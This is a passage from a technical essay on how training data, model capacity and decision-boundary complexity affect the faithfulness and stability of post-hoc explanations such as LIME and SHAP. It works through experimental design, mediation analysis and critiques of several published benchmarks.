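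$$(0.24-0.10)-(0.06-0.04)=0.14-0.02=0.12.$$

The data have a larger average effect than capacity (0.12 against 0.08), but this doesn't show that they matter more, because their share of the rise in error depends on which we change first. The error rate rises from 0.04 in the easiest cell to 0.24 in the hardest. If we change the data first, the error rises by 0.06, and the larger model then adds 0.14. If we change the model first, the error rises by 0.02, and the harder data then add 0.18. The data account for 30% of the total rise in the first case and 90% in the second.

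The total rise of 0.20 can't be divided uniquely between data and capacity. Harder data alone would produce 0.06 of it and a larger model alone would produce 0.02. The remaining 0.12 appears only when both are present, so assigning it to either one would be arbitrary. The two main effects add up to 0.20 because averaging over both orders splits the interaction equally, which is also how SHAP divides the contribution of a product between two features. It is more useful to report that the larger model adds 0.14 on the hard data and only 0.02 on the easy data.

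The coefficient for data in a regression depends on how the levels are coded, so the output of statistical software can be misread. If easy data and the small model are coded as 0 and the alternatives as 1, the coefficient is 0.06, which is the effect of data for the small model only. If the two levels are coded as −0.5 and 0.5, the coefficient is the main effect, 0.12. An interaction can also depend on the scale. If the larger model's error on hard data were 0.15, the larger model would multiply the error by 1.5 on both datasets, so there would be no interaction in ratios. There would still be an interaction in differences, because the larger model would add 0.05 to the error on hard data and 0.02 on easy data. The analyst should choose the scale before seeing the results.

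Estimating an interaction also takes more seeds than estimating a main effect. With five seeds per cell and a standard deviation of 0.03 between seeds, the standard error is 0.013 for each main effect and 0.027 for the interaction. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the main effects would take four times as many seeds.

#### How label noise creates an interaction

In the earlier example, the true boundary was flat, $x_2=0$, and labels were randomly flipped. Suppose 10% of them are flipped this time. The wrong labels can't bend the boundary of logistic regression, but a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, forms a separate region around each isolated mislabelled example.

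The next table gives the approximate length of each boundary, based on the average geometry of randomly scattered points and ignoring effects at the edges of the rectangle.

| | Logistic regression | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples, clean labels | 6.3 | 8 |
| 1,000 examples, 10% of labels flipped | 6.3 | 45 |
| 4,000 examples, 10% of labels flipped | 6.3 | 86 |

Label noise hardly changes the first model's boundary, and flexibility hardly matters when the labels are clean, but noise and flexibility together make the boundary more than five times as long. Extra data also lengthen the nearest-neighbour boundary when labels are noisy, because they include more mislabelled examples. With clean labels, its length would stay at about 8 for either sample size.

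In neural networks, the effect of wrong labels on the boundary can peak at an intermediate width. When Somepalli and colleagues gave 20% of the training images wrong labels, the class regions broke into many fragments at a width of about 10, where the networks had just enough capacity to fit most of the training data. At a width of 64, the boundaries were smooth again and the mislabelled images lay near the middle of their own regions, so fitting the wrong labels did not require most of the fragments seen at width 10. An experiment with only widths 4 and 64 would have missed this peak, so step 2 needs at least one width near the point where the training error approaches zero.

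A wide network may also have a complicated boundary even where its score changes smoothly. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found that the largest networks predicted the wrong labels smoothly and confidently around the corrupted examples. Each of these regions adds to the boundary, but a gradient explanation could be quite stable inside it.

### How much of the effect passes through the boundary?

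An effect of the data on explanations doesn't have to involve the boundary. Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect travels through an intermediate variable, in this case the boundary measurements from step 3. Suppose the four cells have these average boundary scores, again invented:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy data | 1 | 2 |
| Hard data | 2 | 6 |

The calculation also needs the slope $b$, the change in surrogate error for each extra unit of boundary score. The four cell averages can't determine it, because a model with separate terms for data, capacity and their interaction already fits all four exactly. The slope has to come from differences between networks in the same cell, which share their settings but may have learned different boundaries. Suppose networks with more complicated boundaries have higher errors, with $b=0.03$.

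The average boundary score rises from 1.5 on the easy data to 4 on the hard data. The boundary therefore carries $2.5\times0.03=0.075$ of the data effect of 0.12. The same calculation for the other effects gives:

| Effect | Total | Through the boundary | Other routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.12 | 0.075 | 0.045 |
| Capacity | 0.08 | 0.075 | 0.005 |
| Interaction | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

In this example, capacity affects explanations almost entirely through the boundary, whereas more than a third of the data effect takes some other route.

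These figures depend on two assumptions. The first is that $b$ is the same in every cell, which the experimenter can check by estimating it separately in each. The second is that nothing else makes both the boundary more complicated and the explanations worse. This is much harder to defend, because the experimenter chose the data and the model but not the boundary each seed produced. For example, a network with a complicated boundary may also have a sharply curved score, and the curvature, rather than the boundary, may raise the surrogate error.

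Including curvature as a second intermediate variable helps only if it isn't closely correlated with the first. A better check is to change the boundary directly, either with hand-written functions or with a training penalty that targets the boundary, such as Wu and colleagues' tree regularisation. If the slope from such an experiment differs greatly from the slope across seeds, the mediation estimate isn't trustworthy.

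### How the design can fail

| Problem | Symptom | Check or remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy differs between cells | Explanation error follows test error, even among networks in one cell | Compare networks with similar accuracy and different boundaries |
| The number of features rises with difficulty | Adding irrelevant features to the easy data reproduces the effect | Give every dataset the same number of features |
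| Inputs lie nearer the boundary in some cells | The effect shrinks among inputs at equal distances | Report results for all inputs and for inputs at matched distances |
| There are too few datasets for the properties compared | Leaving out one dataset changes which property seems to matter | Choose a few properties in advance and add datasets |
| The boundary measure is noisy | Two measurements of the same network disagree | Sample more of the boundary and correct for the disagreement |

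An inaccurate model can still have faithful explanations. *Evolving Explanations* (2026) tested written explanations of formulas that a program had fitted to data. On one synthetic dataset, the formulas accounted for as little as 12% of the variation, yet 90% of the explanation runs converged. Accuracy can be hard to separate from the boundary, because Mouton and colleagues found that fragmentation closely followed test error as width changed. Adjusting for accuracy statistically can also remove a real effect. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier creates islands around mislabelled examples, which both complicate its boundary and lower its accuracy, so holding accuracy constant would hide part of their effect.

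Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equally faithful explanations. *On the Robustness of Post-hoc GNN Explainers to Label Noise* (2023) reports that, for networks that classify graphs, one measure of explanation fidelity fell substantially at levels of label noise where the networks themselves remained robust.

**Number of features.** Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, studied how explanations depend on the number of minority-class examples per feature. For their tree-based model, they doubled this ratio by making the classes more balanced. For logistic regression, they raised it from about 5 to 18 by using a dataset with 14 features instead of 53. Better explanations for logistic regression could therefore come from the higher ratio or from having fewer features to choose between.

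More inputs lie close to a complicated boundary than to a simple one. With a flat boundary at $x_2=0$, 20% of inputs lie within 0.2 of it. For the nearest-neighbour classifier with 1,000 examples and 10% label noise, at least two thirds do. For someone using the system, this closeness is part of the effect of a complicated boundary, so the results for all inputs are relevant. Matching inputs by distance answers the narrower question of whether the boundary's shape matters beyond how close it is. To estimate distances in a trained network, Somepalli and colleagues averaged the distance to the edge of the class region in 10 random directions from each image. The nearest edge may be much closer than that average.

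With 32 datasets, a correlation between a dataset property and explanation quality is significant at the 5% level if it is stronger than about 0.35 in either direction. A study that tests ten independent properties with no effect has a 40% chance of finding at least one such correlation. Explaining thousands more inputs from the same datasets doesn't help, because inputs from one dataset share all its properties. Synthetic data make it easy to add datasets, but several samples from one setting of the generator represent only that setting.

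**Noisy boundary measures.** Random error in the boundary scores makes the estimated slope too small. Suppose only half the variation in scores between networks in a cell reflects real differences in their boundaries. Measurement error alone would then reduce the estimate of $b$ from 0.03 to about 0.015, and the share of the data effect that seems to pass through the boundary from 63% to 31%. Measuring every network twice, with separate boundary samples, shows how much of the variation is error. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.5 within cells, dividing 0.015 by 0.5 recovers the slope of 0.03, provided that the errors in the two measurements are independent.

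### Results that would refute the claim

The claim must be stated precisely before any result can refute it. One version is that a more complicated boundary causes worse explanations when accuracy, the number of features, estimator noise and distance to the boundary are equal. Several results would refute this version for the method and range of models tested.

1. The boundary changes substantially but explanation error doesn't. A non-significant difference isn't enough, because a small experiment can miss a real effect. The experimenter should decide in advance on the smallest difference that matters, such as 0.02, and show that the whole confidence interval lies within it. With a standard deviation of 0.03 between networks, this takes at least 18 networks in each of the two groups, even if the observed difference is exactly zero.
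2. Explanations get better as the boundary gets more complicated, and this holds for more than one boundary measure and more than one suitable error measure.
3. The effect of the data or the model is just as large among networks with equally complicated boundaries, and repeated measurements show that the boundary scores are reliable. This would refute the claim that the boundary carries the effect, though the data or capacity could still matter by another route.
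4. The effect disappears once every explanation has the same estimator noise. The boundary might still make explanations more expensive to compute, but it wouldn't limit how good they could be.

For methods that explain the score, a simple test can separate the boundary from the score completely. Take the earlier score $g=x_2\,(1+0.5\sin(20x_1))$. With a threshold of 0, the boundary is the flat line $x_2=0$. With a threshold of 0.5, it is the curve

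$$x_2=\frac{0.5}{1+0.5\sin(20x_1)},$$

which swings between 0.33 and 1. The score is the same in both cases, so its gradients, LIME coefficients and SHAP values are the same too, and so is any error measured against the score. The strict causal claim is therefore false for these explanations. What can still be true is that training tends to produce complicated scores and complicated boundaries together, and the factorial experiment can test that.

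Anchors and counterfactuals would change with the threshold, so a complicated boundary could still be what makes them worse. The reverse test multiplies a trained model's score by a positive function such as $e^{3x_1}$, which leaves every predicted class, and so the boundary, unchanged. If this raises LIME's surrogate error as much as going from a model with a simple boundary to one with a complicated boundary does, the complicated boundary isn't needed to explain the rise.

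## What published experiments show about data and model capacity

Few published experiments follow the factorial design. Most change either the dataset or the model and score the explanations without measuring the decision boundary. The clearest example is the 2026 benchmark by Pereira and colleagues, who concluded that boundary complexity affects explanation quality more than predictive performance does.

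### A benchmark across 32 tabular datasets

Pereira and colleagues took classification datasets with 748 to 76,000 examples and two to eight classes from TabArena, a curated collection of tabular data. They tuned and trained three models on each dataset: logistic regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and XGBoost. They explained the predictions with LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation, giving LIME and Kernel SHAP 200 samples per explanation.

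They scored each explanation with five metrics. Two of these, the Faithfulness Estimate and the entropy of the attributions, work as described earlier. The third, Selectivity, is a version of the deletion test, so lower is better. They calculated the last two, average and maximum sensitivity, from 20 small changes to each input. They then grouped the results by the models' F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against missed cases.

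The table gives mean results for three of the ten F1 ranges, using only inputs that all three models classified correctly. Higher faithfulness is better here, whereas the published tables reverse its sign so that lower is always better.

| Metric | Method | F1 50–55% | F1 70–75% | F1 95–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (higher is better) | LIME | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| | Kernel SHAP | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
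| | Feature ablation | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Selectivity (lower is better) | LIME | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| | Kernel SHAP | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| | Feature ablation | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Average sensitivity (lower is better) | LIME | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| | Kernel SHAP | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.40 |
| | Feature ablation | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) | LIME | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
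| | Kernel SHAP | 1.88 | 1.77 | 1.83 |
| | Feature ablation | 0.70 | 0.84 | 1.48 |
| Entropy | LIME | 2.56 | 3.41 | 4.21 |
| | Kernel SHAP | 2.70 | 3.61 | 4.49 |
| | Feature ablation | 1.85 | 2.04 | 2.28 |

Better predictions came with better explanations on only some metrics. As F1 rose, selectivity improved for all three methods, but Kernel SHAP became less faithful and more sensitive. Feature ablation was by far the most faithful, but Pereira and colleagues point out that the faithfulness metric favours it because both work by replacing features. Feature ablation also had the most extreme instability, with a maximum sensitivity of 72.6 in one group of misclassified inputs.

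In eight of the ten F1 ranges, LIME was less faithful on inputs that every model misclassified than on correctly classified ones. In the highest range the difference reversed, and faithfulness was 0.50 for the misclassified inputs and 0.25 for the correctly classified ones. Pereira and colleagues found no direct relation between correct predictions and reliable explanations.

Some of the published numbers look inconsistent. In the highest F1 range, LIME's average sensitivity (0.37) exceeds its maximum sensitivity (0.34), which is impossible if both use the same perturbations and scale. The published averages also fit 31 datasets rather than 32. The mean number of classes is given as 2.419, which matches 75 divided by 31, but no whole number divided by 32 rounds to that value.

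#### Does the benchmark show an effect of the boundary?

Pereira and colleagues did not measure any decision boundaries. They also pooled the results for the three models, so their tables can't show whether explanations were better for logistic regression, which always has a flat boundary, than for the other two, which can have very irregular ones. Separate results for each model would allow a better test, because the explanations covered the same inputs for all three. If complicated boundaries make explanations worse, explanations should be better for logistic regression than for XGBoost on the same dataset, especially where XGBoost learned a very different boundary.

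Kernel SHAP was most faithful on datasets with low F1 scores, which are the hard ones by error rate, so the results by F1 also don't support a simple effect of data difficulty. Pereira and colleagues suggest that the datasets with high F1 scores were more complex in another sense, because they tended to have more features and their explanations had higher entropy.

The main evidence for this is the correlation of 0.71 between entropy and the number of features. The correlations for the other metrics were reported as weak to moderate. But the maximum possible entropy rises with the number of features, which would produce some correlation even if the explanations contained no information about the models. One dataset has 1,776 features and no other has more than 150, so the widest dataset accounts for over 90% of the variation in feature counts. Suppose the other counts are evenly spaced on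 a logarithmic scale from 4 to 150, which gives an average close to the real one. If every explanation then had the maximum entropy, or fell short of it by the same amount, the rising maximum alone would produce a correlation of about 0.67, close to the reported 0.71.

Estimator noise may also have raised the entropy. If $d$ attributions are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero, their entropy is about $\ln d - 0.28$, which is 7.20 for the 1,776 features of the widest dataset. The highest entropies in the benchmark were 7.19 for Kernel SHAP and 7.16 for LIME. Both almost certainly come from that dataset, because an entropy of 7.16 requires nearly 1,300 features. Feature ablation, which uses no random samples, never exceeded 6.53. This is consistent with noise having raised the other two, though real attributions could be spread as evenly by coincidence.

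The same noise could explain why Kernel SHAP became less faithful in the higher F1 ranges while feature ablation, which queries the model separately for each feature, did not.

LIME has a different problem with datasets that have many features. The benchmark gave nearby samples more weight using a bell curve of width 0.1. A sample that differs from the input by 0.1 in each of four features is 0.2 away and gets a weight of 0.14. With 36 features, it is 0.6 away and gets a weight of about 0.00000002. LIME also used a ridge penalty, which pulls coefficients towards zero when the samples have little total weight. This could make the explanations look stable while revealing little about the model, which fits the finding that LIME was usually the most stable method and the least faithful. Pereira and colleagues also suspected the width of the neighbourhood.

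The benchmark is good evidence that explanation scores vary widely between datasets and that accuracy doesn't predict them well. It doesn't show that the decision boundary causes this variation, because the number of features could produce much of the pattern through the entropy ceiling and the fixed number of samples. Pereira and colleagues plan to remove unimportant features one at a time and retrain the models, which would help separate these possible causes.

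### An earlier benchmark of agreement between tools

In *Does Dataset Complexity Matters for Model Explainers?*, José Ribeiro, Silva and colleagues (2021) tested whether different tools agree less about models trained on complex datasets. (This is not the Ribeiro who co-invented LIME.) They trained a random forest and a gradient-boosting model on each of 41 datasets, then ranked the features of all 82 models with six tools (CIU, Dalex, Eli5, Lofo, SHAP and Skater). These rankings are global, meaning they describe a feature's importance to the whole model. The body of the paper correctly gives the total as 492 rankings, so the 592 in the abstract is probably a misprint.

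Ribeiro and colleagues sorted the datasets into clusters using 15 properties, such as the number of features and the balance between classes. They dropped a cluster of three datasets, which left a cluster of 21 that they considered more complex and a cluster of 17 that they considered simpler. In the complex cluster, the correlations between the tools' rankings were mostly low or negligible and varied little. In the simple cluster, the correlations varied much more and included both strongly positive and strongly negative values. They concluded that complex datasets lead to complex models, which have many possible explanations.

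Chance could produce this difference. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of $n$ features averages zero, with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}.$$

The Spearman correlation between two random rankings has a standard deviation of 0.58 for 4 features and 0.13 for 57. With four features, one in six random pairs of rankings has a correlation of at least 0.8. According to the cluster descriptions, the complex datasets have more features than average and the simple ones have fewer. Random rankings would therefore also have correlations close to zero in the complex cluster and widely scattered ones in the simple cluster.

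Ribeiro and colleagues say their plots show no dependence on the number of features. But chance changes the spread of the correlations without changing their average, so looking for a rise or fall with the number of features could miss this effect. A fairer comparison would divide each correlation by the standard deviation expected by chance, or shuffle the rankings to estimate the agreement expected by chance for each dataset.

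The paper's lists of datasets also contradict its description of the clusters. The "complex" list includes Haberman, with 3 features, and banknote authentication, with 4, while the "simple" list includes Spambase, with 57, and Sonar, with 60. Each list has the right number of datasets for its cluster, so either the lists or the descriptions may have been swapped. The correlations suggest it was the lists, because rankings of three or four features are unlikely to produce values tightly grouped around zero, and rankings of three features can't produce a correlation of zero.

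If the lists are correct, chance can't explain the result, but the result would then mean the opposite, that the tools agree less on the smaller datasets. The clusters also weren't sharply separated, with an average silhouette score (a measure of separation with a maximum of 1) of 0.28.

Even a reliable result would measure agreement between the tools rather than the quality of their explanations, because the tools measure different things. Lofo ranks a feature by how much performance falls without it, Skater by how much predictions change when it is perturbed, and SHAP by its average contribution. The six tools hardly agreed on wdbc, a breast cancer dataset that is one of the paper's examples. Many of its 30 features are strongly correlated, so several could swap places in a ranking without much change in the model.

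### Different models trained on the same data

Holding the data fixed removes most of these problems, because the number of features and the difficulty of the classes stay the same.

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) examined cases where whoever gives an explanation has a reason to mislead, such as a bank that has refused a loan. They argue, among other things, that such a provider can influence the explanation by choosing between equally accurate models. They trained linear regression and a random forest to predict whether a diabetes patient's disease would progress more than the median. The models had test accuracies of 71% and 74% and agreed on 94% of predictions. Even when both models made the same prediction for a patient, their SHAP values could be quite different.

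Similarly, in the wavy example, the classifiers with $k=1$ and $k=20$ agree on about 96% of inputs but have very different gradients at $(0,0.5)$, each correct for its own model. Bordt and colleagues compared the explanations with each other, not with the models' behaviour, so the differences they found likewise don't show that either explanation was wrong.

Their results for counterfactuals are more informative about the boundary, because counterfactuals depend only on the predicted class. They used a gradient-boosted tree model to generate counterfactuals for a typical person in the German Credit dataset. Fewer than half of these also changed the decision of a logistic regression model, although the two models' accuracies differed by only two percentage points.

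In a breast cancer dataset, linear regression had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, while a random forest had none. A linear score keeps rising or falling as one feature changes, so a large enough change in almost any feature crosses the boundary. In a forest, each tree's output stops changing once a feature has passed its last threshold, and many trees may not use that feature at all, so changing one feature may not change enough votes. Counterfactuals for the forest have to change more features, which may make them harder to read or act on, but they can still be correct.

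Explanations can look similar even when models have learned different things. Bordt and colleagues trained linear regression on the breast cancer data twice, once with the real labels and once with random ones. Test accuracy fell from 96% to 36%, yet it was hard to tell from the SHAP plots which model had learned the real labels. Both models have flat boundaries, so this problem can occur even when the boundary is simple.

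### Fidelity as a network becomes more complicated

Sun, Sudjianto and Zhang made the comparison closest to the central claim in *Evaluating Perturbation-based Post-hoc Explainer Fidelity Using Inherently Interpretable Models*, an undated paper whose latest references are from 2022. They kept the dataset and the network's size fixed and varied the complexity of the function the network learned.

Sun and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two layers of 20 units on the German Credit dataset. They varied an L1 penalty on the weights, which gave networks with 11 to 634 linear pieces. A toolbox called Aletheia can extract the exact linear model for each piece of such a network's score. For each of 50 test inputs, they compared the feature rankings from LIME and Kernel SHAP with the ranking from the exact linear model at that input.

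Agreement fell steadily as the number of pieces rose. One measure, rank agreement, is the share of the top five features that appear in the same position in both rankings. At 634 pieces it was 0.128 for LIME and 0.188 for Kernel SHAP, so on average fewer than one of the five features matched. Random rankings of 20 features would score 0.05. LIME and SHAP also agreed less with each other. The share of top features with the same position and the same sign in both fell from 0.820 at 11 pieces to 0.244 at 634.

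This is better evidence than either benchmark provides that the model itself has an effect, because the number of features and the training data can't explain the trend. But the exact linear model is a gradient explanation, and LIME and SHAP are designed to calculate something else. In the wavy example, going from $k=1$ to $k=20$ moves $x_1$ to the top of the gradient's ranking but not LIME's or SHAP's. Agreement with the gradient therefore falls, even though each method produces exactly what it is meant to.

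A fairer test would compare each method's estimates with the exact values they approximate. With 20 features, computing exact SHAP values means evaluating about a million subsets, which is feasible for such a small network. LIME's coefficients could be compared with those fitted to a very large sample. If the estimates stayed close to these targets at 634 pieces, the fall in agreement would reflect a growing difference between the quantities the methods estimate, not a loss of accuracy.

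The more complicated networks also overfitted, with the gap between training and test performance widening beyond about 150 pieces. German Credit has only 1,000 examples, so 634 pieces leave fewer than two examples per piece on average. The study can't separate the effect of complexity from that of overfitting, and its results come from one dataset. The number of pieces also describes the whole score, but only some pieces meet the decision boundary.

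#### Results for other interpretable models

Sun and colleagues then compared four kinds of model on ten datasets, half of them regression tasks. A GAM (generalised additive model) adds up a smooth curve for each feature. EBM and GAMI-Net add up curves or steps for single features, and here they could also include up to ten pairwise interactions. The fourth model was a ReLU network with a fixed L1 penalty. The table shows the average rank correlation with the exact explanation, calculated from the published results. The measure runs from −1 to 1 and gives more weight to the top features.

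| Model | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| GAM | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| EBM | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| GAMI-Net | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| ReLU network | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Agreement was worst for the GAM, even though it has no interactions, and best for the ReLU network, which can represent interactions between any number of features. Sun and colleagues suggest that LIME and SHAP do well on the ReLU network because it is piecewise linear. This is plausible for LIME, because a linear model fits a linear piece exactly.

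It can't be the whole explanation for SHAP, because exact SHAP values recover the contributions in a sum such as a GAM. Yet on a regression dataset about toxicity in water, the correlation between Kernel SHAP's ranking and the GAM's exact ranking was −0.01. That dataset has only nine attributes, so Kernel SHAP's default settings let it use every subset of features instead of a random sample. Either the two rankings used different definitions of importance or something else went wrong in the comparison. The differences between kinds of model therefore don't show how well SHAP handles complexity.

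### Smoothing a network during training

If complicated models make explanations unstable, training a smoother model should make its explanations more stable. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues tested this with image classifiers in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They were concerned that someone could change an image imperceptibly so that the prediction stays the same but the explanation changes completely.

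Their argument is the curvature bound given earlier, with the size of the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, in the role of $L$. They proposed three ways to make the Hessian smaller:

1. Penalise its size directly during training. Calculating it exactly takes a separate pass through the network for every pixel, so they estimated it from a few random directions.
2. Use weight decay, which penalises large weights. They prove that the size of the Hessian has an upper limit that falls as the weights shrink.
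3. Replace ReLU with Softplus, a smooth version of it:

$$\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\bigl(1+e^{\beta x}\bigr).$$

Its second derivative is at most $\beta/4$, so halving $\beta$ halves the limit on the Hessian if the weights stay the same.

Weight decay can lower this limit a lot in a deep network. Making every weight in a five-layer network 10% smaller lowers the limit by between 47% and 65%, depending on which layers contribute most. Part of this drop is only a change of scale. In a ReLU network without constant terms, the same change makes the score 41% smaller and leaves the predicted classes unchanged.

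Dombrowski and colleagues trained versions of one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, reaching up to 88% accuracy. They added noise that hardly changed the network's output and compared explanations from five methods before and after. The methods used gradients or similar backward passes through the network. Explanations changed less in the networks trained with their techniques, and least when all three were combined. One of their similarity measures was a correlation, which ignores changes of scale, so shrinking the score can't account for that result. Later work on the stability of feature rankings, such as *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022), used the three techniques as baselines.

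These experiments support the claim that smoothing a model's score makes its explanations more stable. For plain gradients, this is almost true by definition. Dombrowski and colleagues didn't measure the decision boundary or test whether the explanations became more faithful.

### Training a model to be easy to explain

Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, trained networks so that a linear explanation would fit them well. Their method, ExpO, adds the following steps to training:

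1. Draw random points around a training example.
2. Calculate the network's output at each point.
3. Fit a linear function to these outputs.
4. Add the mean squared error of the fit to the training loss.

For the wavy score at $(0,0.5)$ and the width used in training, the penalty would be about 0.005 for $k=20$ and 0.00002 for $k=1$. A network would therefore lower its loss by flattening the waves, unless the waves reduced its prediction loss by more than the penalty.

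ExpO was tested on seven regression datasets and one dataset for predicting deaths in hospital. The explanations came from LIME and from MAPLE, a related method that uses a tree ensemble to choose the neighbourhood. ExpO improved their fidelity and stability scores by at least about 25%, and often by more than 50%. Predictions became more accurate on three datasets and stayed about as accurate on the rest. An earlier workshop version, *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019), also reported that stability on images of handwritten digits improved by orders of magnitude.

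ExpO trains networks on nearly the same quantity that the fidelity metric measures, so some improvement is expected. But Plumb and colleagues measured fidelity on new inputs, using a neighbourhood one fifth as wide as in training, so the improvement was not limited to the training examples or the training neighbourhood. In a user study, people also found it easier to use the explanations to change a prediction.

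A regression model has no decision boundary, but its explanations can still be faithful or unfaithful, and changing the shape of its output can improve them. The regression results therefore support the approximation argument about the score and show that the effect doesn't require a boundary.

Plumb and colleagues also found that LIME has difficulty with small decision trees. A tree with one split has the simplest possible boundary, but the tree's score jumps at that boundary. For an input on the boundary, the best-fitting straight line accounts for only 64% of the variation in the score, however narrow LIME's bell-curve neighbourhood is. Tree regularisation, which trains a network to resemble a small tree, could therefore simplify a boundary and make LIME less accurate near it.

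#### Do ordinary weight penalties help?

The studies disagree about whether weight penalties improve explanations. Plumb and colleagues found that standard L1 and L2 penalties had no effect on how well explanations fitted. Sun and colleagues found much better agreement with stronger L1 penalties, and Dombrowski and colleagues found steadier explanations with weight decay, a form of L2 penalty.

The different measures can account for some of this. Weight decay might make gradients steadier without reducing the error of a linear fit over a neighbourhood, and a linear model is easy to explain whatever the strength of the penalty, even if its coefficients are large. The networks also differed. Sun and colleagues' networks overfitted badly without a strong penalty, so they had more unnecessary bends for the penalty to remove. An experiment that applied the same penalties to several datasets and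 reported fidelity, stability and curvature together could test these possibilities.

### Recent results for three neural-network architectures

*ABLE*, which introduced the method that explains the boundary with pairs of inputs, also reports how LIME performed on three kinds of neural network. The MLP is a plain network with two hidden layers, while TabNet and TabTransformer use attention, which lets a network weight features differently for different inputs. Each architecture was trained on the same six datasets, and the scores were averaged over ten random seeds.

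The next table shows the published results averaged over the datasets. Fidelity is the surrogate's fit near the input, measured by $R^2$. Stability is the overlap between the top five features before and after a small change to the input.

| | MLP | TabNet | TabTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME fidelity | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| LIME stability | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| ABLE fidelity (PGD version) | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

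The simplest architecture had the lowest average fidelity and stability with LIME, but the highest fidelity with ABLE. The experiment tested each method on its own neighbourhood, so the two methods' scores aren't directly comparable. But the ranking of the architectures reversed, so which one was hardest to explain depended on the explanation method.

On a credit dataset, the three networks had test accuracies of 81.6% or 81.7%, but LIME's fidelity was 0.41 for the MLP, 0.83 for TabNet and 0.39 for TabTransformer. The data and the number of features were also practically the same, so something else about the models must have caused the difference. It could be the decision boundary, but it could also be how the model's output varies around the inputs. If the output hardly changes in a neighbourhood, fidelity can be low even when the surrogate's absolute error is tiny.

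Across the grid of six datasets and three architectures, differences between datasets account for 54% of the variation in LIME's fidelity and differences between architectures for 26%. The other 20% comes from interactions and noise, which can't be separated using only the published averages. These shares apply only to this selection. The datasets range from 6 to 54 features and from two to seven classes, while all three models are neural networks, so a different mixture could easily make architecture matter more than the dataset.

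In 2026, Cedro and Chlebus reported that explanations of image-recognition networks did not consistently improve as the networks got larger. They scored each explanation by how well it located the object in the image, so a faithful explanation would score badly if the network relied on the background. None of the experiments described here tested a language model.

### Which link each experiment tests

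The table shows which part of the chain from data and model to boundary to explanation each experiment tests.

| Experiment | What varied | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pereira and colleagues | Dataset, with three model families pooled | The whole chain from data to explanation scores, without the boundary |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Dataset, with two model families | The effect of data on agreement between tools |
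| Bordt and colleagues | Model family | The effect of the model on what an explanation contains; for counterfactuals, the effect of the boundary |
| Sun and colleagues | Strength of an L1 penalty | The effect of the score's complexity on agreement with the gradient |
| Dombrowski and colleagues | Smoothness of the network | The effect of the score's curvature on stability |
| Plumb and colleagues | Penalty on local non-linearity | The effect of the score's shape on fidelity and stability |
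| *ABLE* | Dataset and architecture | The whole chain from data and model to LIME's scores, without the boundary |

The GPEC regularisation test used the learned boundary but didn't score the explanations. None of these experiments measured both boundary complexity and explanation error for the same models, so none tested the second link directly.
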